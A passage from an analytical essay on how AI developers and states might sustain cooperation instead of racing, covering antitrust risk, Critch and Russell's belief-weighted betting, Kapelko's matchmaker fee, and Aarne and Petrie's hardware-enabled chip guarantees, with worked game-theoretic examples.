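Sharing control between companies could also break competition law, as Critch and Krueger acknowledge. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI development. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including one in which Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. Critch and Krueger want governments to help oversee shared systems, and argue that safeguards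 against collusion may have to come first.

### Letting each party bet on itself

Developers who each expect to win a race can together demand more than there is to divide. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows how a joint AI system could satisfy them by making control depend on whose predictions turn out to be right.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If they tell the robot to split the cake, each gets 20. If they tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

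They prove that any efficient joint policy works in a similar way. A policy is efficient if no other would make one party better off, by its own beliefs, without making another worse off. The system follows three steps:

1. It starts with a weight for each party.
2. After each observation, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given to what happened.
3. It chooses the action with the highest weighted total of the parties' expected utilities, using each party's own beliefs.

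With equal starting weights of 1, a red cake leaves Alice with a weight of 0.9 and Bob with 0.1. Giving her the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and splitting it scores 20, so the robot gives her all of it. If both had been only 60% sure, giving her the whole cake would have scored 0.6 × 30 = 18, and the robot would have split it.

Suppose three developers each believe they have a 1/2 chance of winning a race, so each demands half the prize to join a pool. Pooling would prevent the race, so they can't bet on its outcome, but they could bet on which of their methods will do best in the pool's tests. If the best method earns the whole prize and each developer thinks its own method has a 1/2 chance of being best, each expects half the prize and can accept the agreement.

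The bet doesn't stop two developers from leaving if together they are certain to beat the third. If each developer gives its own method a 1/2 chance of doing best and the other two 1/4 each, A thinks its method is twice as likely to do best as B's, and B thinks the opposite. If the two left and made the same bet between themselves, each would expect 2/3 of the prize. Betting therefore helps with overconfidence, but the core of the majority game is still empty.

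Only one developer can win the bet, and the other two will then regret making it. Critch and Russell say such contracts could make negotiations more successful if the parties keep to them after the bets are settled, but a developer that has lost the bet and still has its data centres may break the contract.

The developers could make a smaller bet, in which the one with the best method gets 60% of the prize and the others get 20% each. An optimist would then expect 40% of the prize, which isn't enough if it expects 50% from a safe race. But if the race has a 20% chance of destroying the prize, the optimist also expects 40% from racing, and the smaller bet is just enough.

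The parties must also continue to disagree after learning each other's beliefs, as Critch and Russell assume. If Alice took Bob's confidence as evidence that the cake might be green, the bet would appeal to her less.

### Outside money

Someone outside the pool could pay the developers to stay together. The payment must be at least the cost of stability, which is half the prize in the majority game.

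The cost can be much higher if the developers care about being ahead, because a payment to all of them doesn't put any of them ahead. Each unit paid into the pool adds only 1 − θ to its total utility. The table shows the subsidy needed in the 1, 3, 6 game.

| Positional weight (θ) | Subsidy needed for a core |
|---|---|
| 2/3 or less | none |
| 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.25 |
| 0.95 | 12.75 |
| 1 | no amount is enough |

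At 0.95 the subsidy is more than twice what the developers produce together. A government might still pay if it thought a race would endanger everyone, but it would first have to be sure the pool was safer.

Eduard Kapelko warns in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* that pooling can leave less time for safety research. In the race model he takes from Tan, pooling raises the value of both partners' projects but not the threshold at which they deploy AGI, so they deploy sooner.

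Kapelko proposes a matchmaker that finds labs with useful resources to share, arranges the deal and charges a fee equal to the expected damage from the speed-up. The matchmaker spends the fee on alignment research. The fee is

λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ,

where λ is how quickly safety research works, τ is the time spent on it, D is the damage from a misaligned AGI, k is how much pooling multiplies the value of each project, and μ is how fast that value grows. (This μ is unrelated to the one in the race model above.)

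Suppose λ is 0.2 per year, τ is 5 years, D is 10, k is 1.1 and μ is 0.5 per year. If two equal labs pool, each then deploys about 0.2 years sooner, and the formula adds these to get 0.4. Each year of lost research reduces the chance of safe deployment by about 7.4 percentage points, so the fee is 0.074 × 10 × 0.4, or about 0.3.

The plan fails if too much of the funded research also makes AI more capable. Kapelko proves that beyond a certain level of this leakage, arranging more deals can't bring safety research up to the required level before the leading developer is ready to deploy. He proposes funding only projects that score low on a measure of how closely their results track general capability, but acknowledges that some leakage may be unavoidable.

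Labs might also meet through the matchmaker and then deal directly to save the fee. Kapelko replies that the matchmaker could exclude them from future deals, and that access to those deals should be worth more than one fee. The threat would do little to deter a lab that expected to gain a decisive lead and no longer need partners. Governments could also ignore the matchmaker, although he points out that the United States and China are unlikely to pool their research anyway.

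Kapelko analyses deals between two labs and doesn't show that a pool of all the labs would be stable. The fee would help the full pool only if it cost a departing pair more than the pool. But if the full pool produces the most, it may also speed up development the most and owe the highest fee.

### Guaranteed parity

An agreement could make it harder to get ahead instead of making cooperation more attractive. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an added processor that could prove how the owner had used the chip or block uses that broke agreed rules. Rival states could then check that none of them was secretly building a more powerful system.

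Their model has two states that have agreed to keep the balance of power. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each, and winning a race is worth U(W). If a state breaks the agreement, the other abandons it too and they race. The race ends in catastrophe with probability P(doom), and if it doesn't, the first state to defect wins with probability P(W|D). Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. A state keeps to the agreement if

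U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie think the chips could detect cheating quickly enough to keep the chance below that limit. But if winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%. They also write that defection is never worthwhile when P(doom) is above 1/U(W), but their condition implies that the threshold is 1 − 1/U(W), which is 33% rather than 67% when winning is worth 1.5.

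With three states, two could defect together. Suppose each state gets 1 unit from parity and a winning pair splits all 3 units, 1.5 each. If a pair beats the third state 80% of the time, each member expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from defecting, which is more than the 1 it gets from parity, so the agreement fails. A state defecting alone would have to beat the other two together, so it would have a much smaller chance of winning and would comply.

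A state that is already far ahead may not want to join. If it has an 80% chance of winning a two-state race, it also expects 1.08 from racing. The trailing state could offer concessions, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, to make the agreement worth more than that to the leader. A higher risk of catastrophe would also make the leader more willing to join, since at a 20% risk it expects only 0.96 from racing.

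The chips could also fail. A state that found a way around the restrictions would have a large advantage over rivals whose chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie reply that physically tampering with chips is slow, and that inspectors could test a random sample. Testing one device in 1,000 would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. They admit that a software flaw could spread much faster. Chips that only report violations avoid this problem, but if the agreement collapses, each state can immediately use all its computing power in the race.

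### What works when developers want to be ahead

Subsidies, the matchmaker, and the safety that comes from avoiding a race raise only the common gain. They can hold a pool together if its members care enough about what they produce or about surviving. A developer with a positional weight of 1 gains nothing from them, because they help its rivals equally.

Sharing earnings reduces the lead a pair of developers can gain. If the developers in the 1, 3, 6 game agree to share half of all their earnings equally, whatever groups they form, the core stays non-empty up to a positional weight of 0.82 instead of 0.67. At a weight of 1, they would have to share everything to keep it non-empty. If the prize is rank, sharing earnings doesn't help, because the winner still comes first.

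Betting can appeal even to developers who care only about their lead, since each can expect to gain. At least one must be too optimistic, and it may try to leave the agreement when it finds out.

Guaranteed parity addresses the desire to be ahead most directly. If no pair can gain a lead by leaving, and pooling takes nothing away from anyone, the core is non-empty however much weight the parties give to relative position. A developer that cared only about its lead would still have no reason to sign, and one already ahead would have a reason to refuse unless it expected to fall behind.

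None of these agreements changes how much developers enjoy being ahead for its own sake. But if they want to be ahead as a means to something else, shared control with a veto or reliable limits on each other's chips could reduce that desire.
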